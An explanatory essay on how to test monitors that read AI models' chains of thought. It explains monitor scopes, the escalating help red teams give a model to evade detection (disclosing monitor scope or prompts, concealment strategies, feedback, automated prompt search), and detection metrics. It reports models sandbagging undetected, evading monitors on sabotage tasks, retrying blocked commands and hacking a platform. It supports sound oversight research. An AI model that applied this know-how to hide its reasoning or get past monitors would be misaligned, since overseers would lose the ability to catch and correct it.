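# How hard to push when testing monitors that read an AI model's reasoning

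## What is a reasoning monitor, and why does the strength of a test matter?

A reasoning monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads an AI model's chain of thought (CoT) and flags signs of misconduct. The CoT is the text in which the model works through a task. AI developers run these monitors on agents, which are models that write code, issue commands and use other software with little human attention, and they test the monitors to learn how far to trust them. In a typical test, a model is given a forbidden side task to carry out alongside its ordinary work and tries to finish without being flagged. The people or programs that try to make the monitor fail are called the red team. Their effort varies a great deal between tests, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the red team tried.

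Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever preceded a good result. Models learn this way to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

The training method also explains why the reasoning might reveal a model's misbehavior. This kind of RL rewards the final result and leaves the reasoning unscored, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. The reasoning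 of an older chat model that is only prompted to "think step by step" is less revealing, because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. In the cases that Korbak and colleagues collect, models that exploited a flaw in their reward or manipulated data often said so explicitly in their reasoning.

When a monitor flags a response, the developer can block it, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work this way, including training runs, and its internal system pages staff who can stop a job. Coverage matters as much as accuracy. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

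### What the monitor sees

A monitor's scope is the part of the record it receives. OpenAI's system card distinguishes three scopes. A CoT-only monitor receives the inputs and the reasoning. An action-only monitor gets the inputs, the model's commands, their results and the final output, but not the reasoning. A full-context monitor receives everything, and OpenAI uses this version in production.

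Which scope works best depends on the misconduct. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, is much harder to detect from actions alone because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. The gap between scopes also depends on the model's design. *Looped* language models pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports much lower detection for action-only monitors than for monitors that could read the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, final answers were shorter with more loops and no longer mentioned the hint they were based on, although the reasoning still mentioned it.

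Showing a monitor more information may make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the action log, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the figures are a warning rather than a general estimate. The reasoning may have supplied a plausible excuse for actions that looked suspicious without it.

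### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because of the Transformer, the architecture used by nearly all leading models. If models wrote a chain of thought only out of habit, the case for reading it would be weak.

A Transformer produces text in small units called tokens. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use what lower layers computed at this position or earlier ones. A result computed near the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token as input. The number of layers therefore limits how much work a model can do *in sequence* without writing anything.

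Suppose a model has 100 layers and can do one step of reasoning per layer. It can do a calculation of 80 steps in a single pass, even if each step needs the result of the one before. A calculation of 5,000 such steps would take at least 50 passes, so the model would have to carry intermediate results through the written text at least 49 times. This limit applies only to steps that must happen in sequence. The model can do many other steps side by side within one pass and leave no written trace of them.

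That fact about information flow does not make the text readable, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues argue that training on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use language roughly as people do. They call the two claims together the "externalized reasoning property": for sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it.

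The argument for safety also assumes that the worst harms need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for sabotage, or for a model copying itself out of its developer's control, because such projects require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave the question open for other harms, and they concede that the property guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A sabotage project may take thousands of steps of honest-looking engineering, but the decision that makes it sabotage takes very few, and those might fit inside a single pass.

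Korbak and colleagues' second, weaker reason for optimism is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models often could not keep information out of their reasoning when told to. Unlike the architectural limit, this reason rests only on how models behaved at the time.

### Why the opportunity is fragile

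Korbak and colleagues expected that ordinary development decisions could unintentionally end this opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. As developers scale up RL, the reasoning may drift away from legible English, because rewarding correct results does nothing to keep it readable. Developers may also score the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, and so teach the model to write what scores well. Training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too, because the same network writes both. Finally, new architectures might carry out long chains of reasoning internally, removing the limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down.

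The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, addresses these worries by recommending that the industry, "all else equal", avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning.

Later in 2026 there were signs that models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could accomplish far more tasks without a chain of thought, and AISI's results suggested that the length of task it could manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI also found the model significantly better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, although it was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's follow-up study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links such changes to normal progress.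 Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectural changes, while RL and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

This narrows the argument about serial reasoning without refuting it. The argument covers fewer tasks because a model may now be able to do a task internally that once needed written steps.

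### Being able to hide and being inclined to

Two properties of a model bear on whether a monitor will miss its misconduct. The first is capability: could the model go unnoticed if it tried as well as it can? The second is propensity: how often would it try, with nobody telling it to? (Korbak and colleagues use "propensity" for the habit of thinking out loud, which is a different matter.)

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra under non-adversarial conditions, which don't try to change the model's behaviour, and under adversarial conditions, which push it to evade the monitors. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could sandbag without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI still judges it better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built from 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously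 misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's.

A monitor produced those flag counts, so a lower count could mean either that the model behaved better or that it got better at going unnoticed. OpenAI has other evidence, including tests that plant a trap and score the model's actions directly, but the model may suspect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

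For this reason, measuring capability can support a firmer conclusion than measuring propensity. If a model can't get past a monitor even with its best effort and plenty of help, its inclinations hardly matter for the conduct the test covers. But a model that can get past a monitor won't necessarily do so. Davies and Bearman stress that control over the chain of thought is probably a prerequisite for deliberate concealment but doesn't prove it, because the model would still have to choose to use that control and complete its task while doing so. The blogger thezvi is more pessimistic in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He quotes OpenAI's statement that the successor model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, and predicts that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters. His prediction goes further than OpenAI's statement, which is about what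 the model can do in some tests. He also acknowledges that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts.

### One monitor, two tests

If a monitor catches every case in a test, the monitor may be excellent, or the model may have made little effort to evade it and written out its plan openly.

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between what they bring out and what the model can do. This gap is a well-known problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in all 12 attempts, the institute stressed that its results showed the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. While weak elicitation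 in a hacking test makes the model look less capable than it is, in a monitoring test it makes the monitor look better than it is.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A model maintains a company's software and has a side task of altering a record it has no permission to touch. Monitor A catches 99% of cases where the model states its plan openly and 40% of cases where it conceals the plan competently. Monitor B also catches 99% of the open cases, but it catches 90% of the concealed ones. In the weak test, the model is told only to avoid notice, and it conceals its plan competently in 5% of runs. In the strong test, it gets a lot of help and conceals its plan competently in 90% of runs.

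| Share of violations caught | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 96% | 46% |
| Monitor B | 99% | 91% |

Monitor A's weak-test score is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96%. Its strong-test score is 0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 40%, or about 46%, although the monitor itself is unchanged. The weak test also barely distinguishes a poor monitor from a good one. Over 200 runs, A would catch about 192 violations and B about 197, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even a monitor that missed *every* concealed case would score 94%. The example probably overstates monitor A's strong-test score, because real help would improve the quality of the concealment as well as its frequency, which would lower the 40%.

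Tests that apply no pressure are still useful. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score whether a person can follow a model's ordinary reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. A developer can use these scores to see if a change in training has made either worse. They present this as a complement to adversarial testing. Pushing hard can also make a test artificial. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) observes that deployed models rarely misbehave on demand and that planted misconduct may not resemble the errors they actually make, so it tests monitors on genuine mistakes in difficult physics problems. These mistakes are not artificial, but they involve no attempt to hide anything, and Korbak and colleagues suspect that most of the risk comes from adversaries who try to evade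 the monitor.

A red team can give the model different amounts of help in evading the monitor. At a minimum, it only tells the model to go unnoticed. It can also give the model information about the monitor, written guidance, and feedback on failed attempts. With more effort, it can run an automated search for better prompts or train the model further.

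## What does each level of help give the red team?

An *affordance* is a piece of information, help or search effort that testers give to the red team or to the tested model. The table lists eight levels of help, each named after the affordance it adds. The model has its side task at every level.

| Level | What testers add | Real situation it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing about monitoring | A model breaks a rule without considering who might notice |
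| Awareness | The fact that a monitor exists | A deployed model has read about monitoring in its training data |
| Instruction | A bare request to avoid the monitor | A model has come to hide things by itself, or a malicious user asks it to |
| Scope disclosure | What the monitor sees and doesn't see | A model has read the developer's public documentation |
| Prompt disclosure | The monitor's own instructions | Someone has leaked the instructions, or an agent has found them in the developer's code |
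| Worked strategies | Written advice on concealment | A model has read research on evading monitors |
| Feedback | The results of earlier attempts | An agent notices when the monitor blocks it, and tries again |
| Automated search | A program that tries many prompts and keeps the best | An attacker has time, money and a copy of the monitor |

### What each level adds

A model may consider monitoring even when the prompt doesn't mention it. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", which is chain-of-thought reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Testers can look for such remarks in no-mention runs and analyse those runs separately, although a model may suspect monitoring without writing it down. Newer models may even be aware of monitoring by default, since developers say publicly that they monitor reasoning and models train on published text.

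Telling a model to avoid the monitor, rather than only telling it that the monitor exists, gives it the goal of hiding. The test then measures the model's capability to hide instead of its propensity to do so. Neither version measures its propensity to *misbehave*, because the model is also told to do the side task. OpenAI had to tell GPT-6 Astra to attack a honeypot, a planted target outside its assigned task, because the model made no such attacks unprompted.

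*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a prototype test at the instruction level. METR gave each agent one of six main tasks and one of nine shorter side tasks, and the agent had to do the side task discreetly. Side tasks included copying a line of text into a file and installing a software package with a known security flaw. METR did nothing further to improve the agents' concealment, and only a small minority of runs showed an interesting attempt to conceal the side task.

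Disclosing the monitor's scope helps the red team because a model can move incriminating material to places the monitor doesn't read. This information is often public, as it is for OpenAI's production monitor. Disclosing the monitor's prompt helps more, because the prompt shows what the monitor treats as suspicious and, by omission, what it may ignore. Coding agents work inside their developers' own repositories, so a developer who stores the monitor's prompt there could disclose it by accident.

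The case for supplying worked strategies comes from *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025). Schulz expects widely deployed models to come across detailed descriptions of how to encode reasoning, including in the papers that study the problem. If he is right, a test that withholds these descriptions assumes the deployed model won't know them, which the developer can't guarantee. Filtering the training data would help only partly, because an agent with web access could find the same papers while it works.

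Whether feedback is realistic depends on how the developer responds to a flag. An agent learns it was caught if the developer blocks its action, but not if the developer quietly sends the case to a reviewer. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already gives agents this kind of signal. In its Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands, blocks those it judges unsafe and tells the agent its verdict. In OpenAI's tests at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block right after a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. Auto-review judges commands, not reasoning, but an agent could learn from a reasoning monitor's refusals in the same way.

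Automated search can find prompts that nobody on the red team thought of. Its strength depends on its budget, so a description of the test is incomplete without that budget. Suppose one candidate prompt in 200 would defeat a monitor, and the program draws candidates independently. A search over 20 prompts then has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of finding one that works, while a search over 1,000 has a more than 99% chance. A program that learns from its failures should need fewer attempts. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* observes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, and testers can use these differences to choose a budget.

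Search and feedback can also lead to overfitting, since a prompt tuned on ten tasks may work only on those ten. Testers should search on one set of tasks and measure detection on another. This follows the ordinary machine-learning practice of avoiding data leakage, which UK AISI includes in its protocol.

Schulz also describes an unintended kind of search. Developers fix the problems their monitor finds, so the misbehaviour that remains is disproportionately the kind it misses. This process selects among models and training methods instead of prompts, but it also favours whatever gets past the monitor.

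OpenAI's published tests of Astra use only the first four levels in the table, in various combinations. The table doesn't include training a model against the monitor, because that changes the model and not just the help it receives.

### Why the order is only partial

One test condition clearly offers more help than another only if it includes everything the other offers. Awareness plus an instruction offers more than awareness alone. But an instruction gives the model a reason to hide, while scope disclosure gives it an idea of where to hide. A test can include either one alone, and neither is stronger in general. Even with awareness held fixed, turning the other six affordances on or off gives 64 combinations. The table follows one path through them, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

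More help can't reduce the best result available to a red team, because the red team can discard bad advice. But the model can't discard text that is already in its prompt, and a weaker model may repeat what it was supposed to conceal. In METR's test, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often mentioned the side task directly in output that the monitor could read. A page of concealment strategies would probably have given them more to repeat. Newer models can have a milder form of the problem. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing how, or whether, to obey an instruction about the form of that reasoning.

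Results outside monitoring are similar. UK AISI describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, a pre-registered study of six leading models, examined scaffolds, which are software that organises a model's work into steps. The same scaffold made one model less sycophantic (less prone to tell users what they want to hear) and another more so. Sycophancy is very different from concealment, but the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

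If detection rises after testers add help, the added text may simply have hindered the model. The rise doesn't show that the monitor copes well with stronger attacks, and the earlier condition remains the harder test.

### Help with hiding and help with the task

Concealment help makes it easier to avoid detection, while task help makes it easier to complete the side task. Most of what evaluators call elicitation is task help. METR (2024) recommended giving a model, at a minimum, room to reason in writing, a command line and some way to manage tasks too long for its context window. UK AISI's techniques include giving the model internet access, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. None of these techniques is aimed at evading a monitor, unless testers choose the "best" answer by how little suspicion it arouses.

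Task help can make a monitor look worse even if the agent gets no better at concealment. METR's main measure is the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task *and* the monitor fails to flag it. If an agent completes half of its side tasks and the monitor misses 40% of those, this share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If better tools raise completion to 90%, the share rises to 36%, although the monitor still misses 40% of the completed side tasks.

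METR therefore also reports results for successful runs alone. This removes the arithmetic problem, but the successful runs with and without help may cover different tasks, because an unaided model may succeed only on the easiest side tasks while a model with help also completes harder ones. It seems safer to compare detection on the tasks that the model completes under both conditions.

OpenAI varied task help on its own in two tests. In OAI-repo Sabotage v2, the model works on a coding task in a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems and has a side task, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights. It is always told to hide the side task. In the guided version it also gets step-by-step instructions for one way to carry out the sabotage, and in the unguided version it must find its own. Sneaky Sandbox Escape makes the same comparison with 40 coding tasks and 10 flawed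 sandboxes, which are software enclosures meant to restrict what an agent can reach.

Even then, the two kinds of help are not fully separable. Astra was particularly good at evading CoT-only monitors in the sabotage test when it had the step-by-step guidance, probably because a model with a ready-made method has less planning to write down, so the monitor has less to read. Task help may therefore also serve as concealment help when a monitor reads only the reasoning. The guided version represents a model that already knows the codebase well, which is a realistic possibility for a developer whose agents work in it every day.

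Hiding can also interfere with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some maths problems that OpenAI set as secret side tasks, though it had a high success rate when they were its only task. Such a failure shows that the model couldn't do both jobs at once, but not that the monitor would have caught a model that could.

### Changing one thing at a time

To learn what an affordance does, testers have to change it while the rest of the test stays the same. That means the same model version and reasoning effort, the same main and side tasks, the same tools, and a monitor with the same instructions, scope and threshold for raising a flag. A full experiment would run as follows:

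1. Run the main tasks alone, to collect innocent cases, and the side tasks alone, to learn whether the model can do them.
2. Combine the two without mentioning a monitor.
3. Add one affordance, repeat every task several times, and compare the result with the previous condition.
4. Add the next affordance and keep the earlier ones in place.
5. Starting from the condition with the most help, take away one affordance at a time.

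The last step is there because affordances can depend on each other. In this invented example, the figures are the share of violations that the monitor catches:

| | Scope not disclosed | Scope disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to hide | 98% | 96% |
| Instruction to hide | 95% | 60% |

A tester who tries each affordance separately would find both nearly harmless. A tester who adds the instruction first and then the scope would attribute 3 points of the drop to the instruction and 35 to the scope. In the opposite order, the tester would attribute 2 points to the scope and 36 to the instruction. The tester needs all four cells to see that the damage comes from the combination.

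OpenAI's sandbagging test on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, comes close to the one-change design. The control condition contains only the original task. In successive conditions, OpenAI added an instruction to sandbag, a mention that the model's reasoning is monitored, and an instruction to evade detection. It used 400 questions with three samples each.

The honeypot test doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because in its awareness condition the model is told both that a monitor exists and that the monitor can't see its actions. Detection fell well below the baseline in this condition, whereas awareness alone made little difference in the WMDP test. This comparison can't show whether knowing the monitor's blind spot caused the drop, because attacking a server and answering multiple-choice questions are very different tasks. The honeypot test lacks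 a condition in which the model is told that a monitor exists but nothing about what it sees.

Each affordance adds text to the prompt, and the wording or length of that text could also change a model's behaviour, whatever information it contains. Testers can check for this by trying several wordings of the same information and a neutral passage of similar length. *Prism*, a tool for automating research on evaluations, applies the same logic more generally by altering one feature of a test, running the variants and comparing the model's behaviour.

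The length of the reasoning, however, should be allowed to vary. Astra wrote much less reasoning when it had information about the monitor, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. Comparing only runs with equally long reasoning would discard part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

### What the monitor gets

A monitor also has affordances, including its scope, which is what it can observe. *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that this may include the agent's internal neural activity as well as its text and actions. Access to the agent's reasoning can greatly improve detection. Among METR's runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught an average of 52% when they couldn't read its reasoning and 80% when they could.

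METR and OpenAI withhold the side-task instructions from the monitor. This makes sense if the side task represents a goal the model developed on its own, since no instructions would exist. It makes less sense if the side task represents a malicious user's request, because a deployed monitor that receives the inputs could read that request.

Testers also decide what the monitor looks for. METR's monitor is given the main task and estimates how likely it is that the agent was doing something else. In OpenAI's test with secret maths problems, the monitor is told to look for irrelevant maths, and a full-context version always caught Astra. A developer would have no reason to give a production monitor that specific instruction. On WMDP, OpenAI's specialised CoT-only monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging, even when the model was told to evade it, while the general first layer of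 the production system caught almost none. Those two monitors also differ in scope, so the gap may not be due only to the difference in instructions.

Schulz suggests giving the monitor the same worked strategies as the red team when monitoring tests before release, where the developer controls what information both sides have. The argument seems to extend to deployment, at least for published strategies, because a competent developer would read the same papers as the attacker. Testing the old monitor first shows how much damage a new strategy does when the monitor isn't prepared for it, and testing again after an update shows how much of that damage the developer can repair. A test that helps the red team and updates the monitor in one step can't measure either.

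A better comparison would be to run both monitors against the red team with and without the strategies, with thresholds set so that both monitors flag the same share of innocent runs. Otherwise the updated monitor might catch more violations only because it flags more of everything. For automated search, testers also need to state whether the search or the monitor was updated last. A search tuned against the old monitor may fail against the updated one, but the developer still won't know how well the updated monitor would do against a new search.

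## How is a monitor's performance measured at each level?

Testers sort the runs from each condition by two facts: whether the run contains a violation, and whether the monitor flagged it. Three rates follow from the counts:

- *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the number of flagged violations divided by the number of violations.
- The *false positive rate* is the number of flagged innocent runs divided by the number of innocent runs.
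- The *true negative rate* is the share of innocent runs that the monitor leaves alone, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without one of the other two measures. OpenAI combines recall and the true negative rate in a score called g-mean². *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) defines the ordinary g-mean as the geometric mean √(recall × true negative rate), so its square would be recall × true negative rate. This product is an inference from the name, because OpenAI states in its system cards only that g-mean² depends on both rates. The exact formula in Guan and colleagues (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's tests, may differ.

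If the inference is right, a monitor with 90% recall and a 90% true negative rate scores 81%, and one that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that flags runs at random has an expected score of at most 25%, which it reaches by flagging half of them. The score treats the two kinds of error alike, although a developer wouldn't. A monitor with 95% recall and a 40% false positive rate scores 57%, and so does one with 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If all 54,218 coding tasks in OpenAI's deployment simulation were innocent, the first monitor would raise about 21,700 false alarms and the second about 2,700.

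Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is a poor way to compare tests because it depends on how many violations the testers put in. With 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, precision is 94% if half the runs are violations, but under 2% if one run in a thousand is. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's reasoning with its planned path, using 9 unsafe cases and 91 others. Even when people judged whether the reasoning matched the path, precision was only 27%.

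### Fixing the threshold on innocent runs

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and flag runs that score above some threshold. Testers can get any recall (the share of violations caught) they like by moving the threshold. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall with a 5% false positive rate, and testers then tell the model what the monitor can see. At the same threshold, recall falls to 60%. Testers can bring it back to 90% by lowering the threshold, but the false positive rate then rises to 30%. Anyone who compared only the recall before the disclosure with the recall after this adjustment would conclude that the disclosure had no effect.

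To prevent this, testers can choose the threshold using innocent runs, before looking at any violations, and keep it the same at every level of help. A developer has plenty of innocent runs, and its staff can review only a limited number of false alarms. Tuning the threshold to the violations at each level would be realistic only if the developer knew how the current attacker hides. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets its thresholds on ordinary harmless traffic, allowing 10% false positives.

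Between two *monitors*, whose scores may be on different scales, testers should match the false positive rates instead.

An affordance can also change the innocent runs. A model that knows about the monitor may write less reasoning on ordinary work too, and the monitor may flag that as suspicious. Testers should therefore give some runs the same information about the monitor but no side task. If the false positive rate at the fixed threshold rises from 5% to 12%, they should report the rise beside the recall. They could also report the recall at a new threshold that brings the false positive rate back to 5%.

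A threshold that works on one set of innocent cases may fail on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, used a threshold that produced no false alarms in 192 calibration cases for either of two models. With new request templates and source formats, it produced 15 false alarms in 192 replies from one model and 69 in 192 from the other. Chance can't explain the 69, since zero in 192 would be very unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.5%. The stricter threshold also cut recall for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. These results are a reason to measure a reasoning monitor's false positive rate on fresh innocent runs that resemble the test's main tasks.

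Sometimes no threshold is usable. In one setup in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 63% of harmless records got the top suspicion score of 10, so any threshold that flagged anything would have flagged at least those records. Even a monitor with good overall accuracy can do badly when false alarms have to be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes detectors with strong accuracy but false positive rates of 15.3% for unsafe content and 17.3% for hallucinations. Their recall dropped sharply when the threshold was set to keep false positives low.

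Calibrating a monitor on innocent runs controls its false alarm rate but does not guarantee recall against an attacker. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends a single calibrated threshold as a simple way to get statistical guarantees, but warns that the monitor inherits the weaknesses of the signal it uses, including vulnerability to adversaries.

### Why recall isn't enough

Suppose testers run 200 attempts at a set of side tasks, first giving the model little help and then giving it more. The threshold stays the same, and recall counts only successful side tasks.

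| | Less help | More help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Successful side tasks | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Successes flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| Successes not flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Unseen successes, as a share of attempts | 15% | 15% |

The share of attempts that succeed undetected, METR's main measure, is 0.15 at both levels of help, even though recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50 with more help. This share equals task success × (1 − recall), which is 0.60 × 0.25 with less help and 0.30 × 0.50 with more.

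One explanation is that the model hid better but failed more side tasks as a result. If so, the developer should worry, because a more capable model might hide just as well without the failures. At 60% task success and 50% recall, the share of attempts that succeed without being caught would double to 30%.

But the same numbers could arise even if the model got no better at hiding. Suppose the extra text merely confused the model, so that it failed 60 side tasks on which the monitor would have caught it. That leaves 60 of the original 120 successes, and the monitor catches 30 of them. Recall drops to 50% only because the monitor would have caught all the successes that were lost. Testers should therefore also compare detection on the tasks that the model completes under both conditions.

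So a test should report recall, task success and unseen successes for every level. Recall alone doesn't show how often the side task works, and unseen successes alone can hide a sharp drop in detection. Readers need task success to tell whether the side task's success rate or the detection rate changed. The test should also report raw counts so that readers can calculate other rates.

One such rate is the share of all attempts that the monitor flags, including failed ones. If the monitor flagged 40 of the 80 failures in the first condition, it flagged 130 of all 200 attempts, or 65%. A developer may care about this rate because a clumsy failure can reveal a dangerous model before it succeeds. The rate of undetected successes per attempt understates the risk if the attacker can retry.

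### OpenAI's suite of monitorability tests

The largest set of measurements with little or no help comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations, of three types, in 24 environments. The properties include misconduct, such as cheating on a coding task, and harmless behaviour, such as using a particular theorem.

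In *intervention* tests, testers change something in the model's environment and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. For example, they might add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model picks answer C in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the hint clearly matters. But in about 20 of every 100 runs with the hint, the model would probably have chosen C anyway, and no one can tell which 20, so the correct label for an individual run is uncertain. OpenAI therefore uses what it calls "cross-fit filtering" to reduce the influence of cases dominated by noise. Cross-fitting generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another, so that the same chance fluctuation can't affect both the selection and the score.

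*Process* tests use tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires one of several theorems. Human experts list the possible methods, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.

*Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that can be measured reliably in the output. In a coding task, testers might check whether the model exploited a flaw in the task's tests, then ask the monitor to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions. These tests are the closest type to a red-team test with a side task.

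OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The monitored models included OpenAI's own and three from elsewhere that expose their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But results varied across the test suite, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to agree with the user about a moral question.

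OpenAI also found that a smaller model thinking for longer could nearly match a larger one thinking briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in that comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Asking the model a follow-up question after its answer also helped monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answer without the reasoning behind it.

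In most of these tests, the model isn't told to hide anything, so the large advantage for reasoning monitors may shrink once a model has an incentive to write less.

### GPT-6 Astra without adversarial pressure

OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, with three outcome-property tests it had added for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, and so was its full record, though its actions were easier to monitor.

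At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment. Most of the gap in the reasoning came from Astra writing less. It often left out evidence the monitor needed, and its reasoning was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's.

Differences in reasoning length alone can make a monitor's recall differ between two models. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations when the reasoning is long and 50% when it is short, whichever model wrote it. If one model writes long reasoning in 80% of runs and the other in 30%, recall is 82% for the first and 62% for the second. Recall is the same for both models when reasoning of the same length is compared.

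A developer replacing Sol with Astra at the same effort setting still needs the unmatched figures, because they include the effect of shorter reasoning. Matching by length helps explain the loss, since it shows whether reasoning of a given length is as informative as before. On SHADE-Arena (agent tasks with a secret side task), Impossible Coding Tasks and a health test about missing evidence, the gap between the models largely closed for longer reasoning. It remained on Destructive Actions, which tests whether a coding agent damages work it should protect, and on Patient Opinion, in which a patient proposes a diagnosis. In these cases the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds Astra gave in its reasoning looked independent of the intervention.

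Matching by reasoning length also has limits. A terse model's long reasoning may come from its hardest tasks or highest effort settings, while a wordier model routinely reasons at that length. On Confirmation Consent, a test of needless requests for permission, the two models' reasoning lengths barely overlapped.

OpenAI also read individual runs to find out why scores had changed. For the action-only monitor, several of Astra's apparent gains had little to do with greater openness:

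| Test where Astra scored higher | What explained the difference |
|---|---|
| Patient Opinion | Astra's final answers cited the patient's suggestion more often |
| GPQA Encoded (science questions with a hint) | Final answers cited the hint more often |
| SHADE-Arena, high effort | Astra was worse at hiding the violation |
| Confirmation Consent, medium effort | Sol's lower score rested on two missed cases |
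| Impossible Coding Tasks | The monitor raised more false alarms on Sol |

OpenAI counts only the first two as clear improvements. The SHADE-Arena result matters most for red teaming. Both models tried to conceal the same violation, and the gain came from Astra doing it less well, not from the monitor or from good intentions on Astra's part.

### Few cases and wrong labels

In the invented 200-attempt test, recall fell from 75% to 50%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. The Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, gives intervals of about 67% to 82% and 38% to 62%, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The rate of unseen successes was 15% in both conditions, with an interval of about 11% to 21% in each, so the true rates could still differ by several points.

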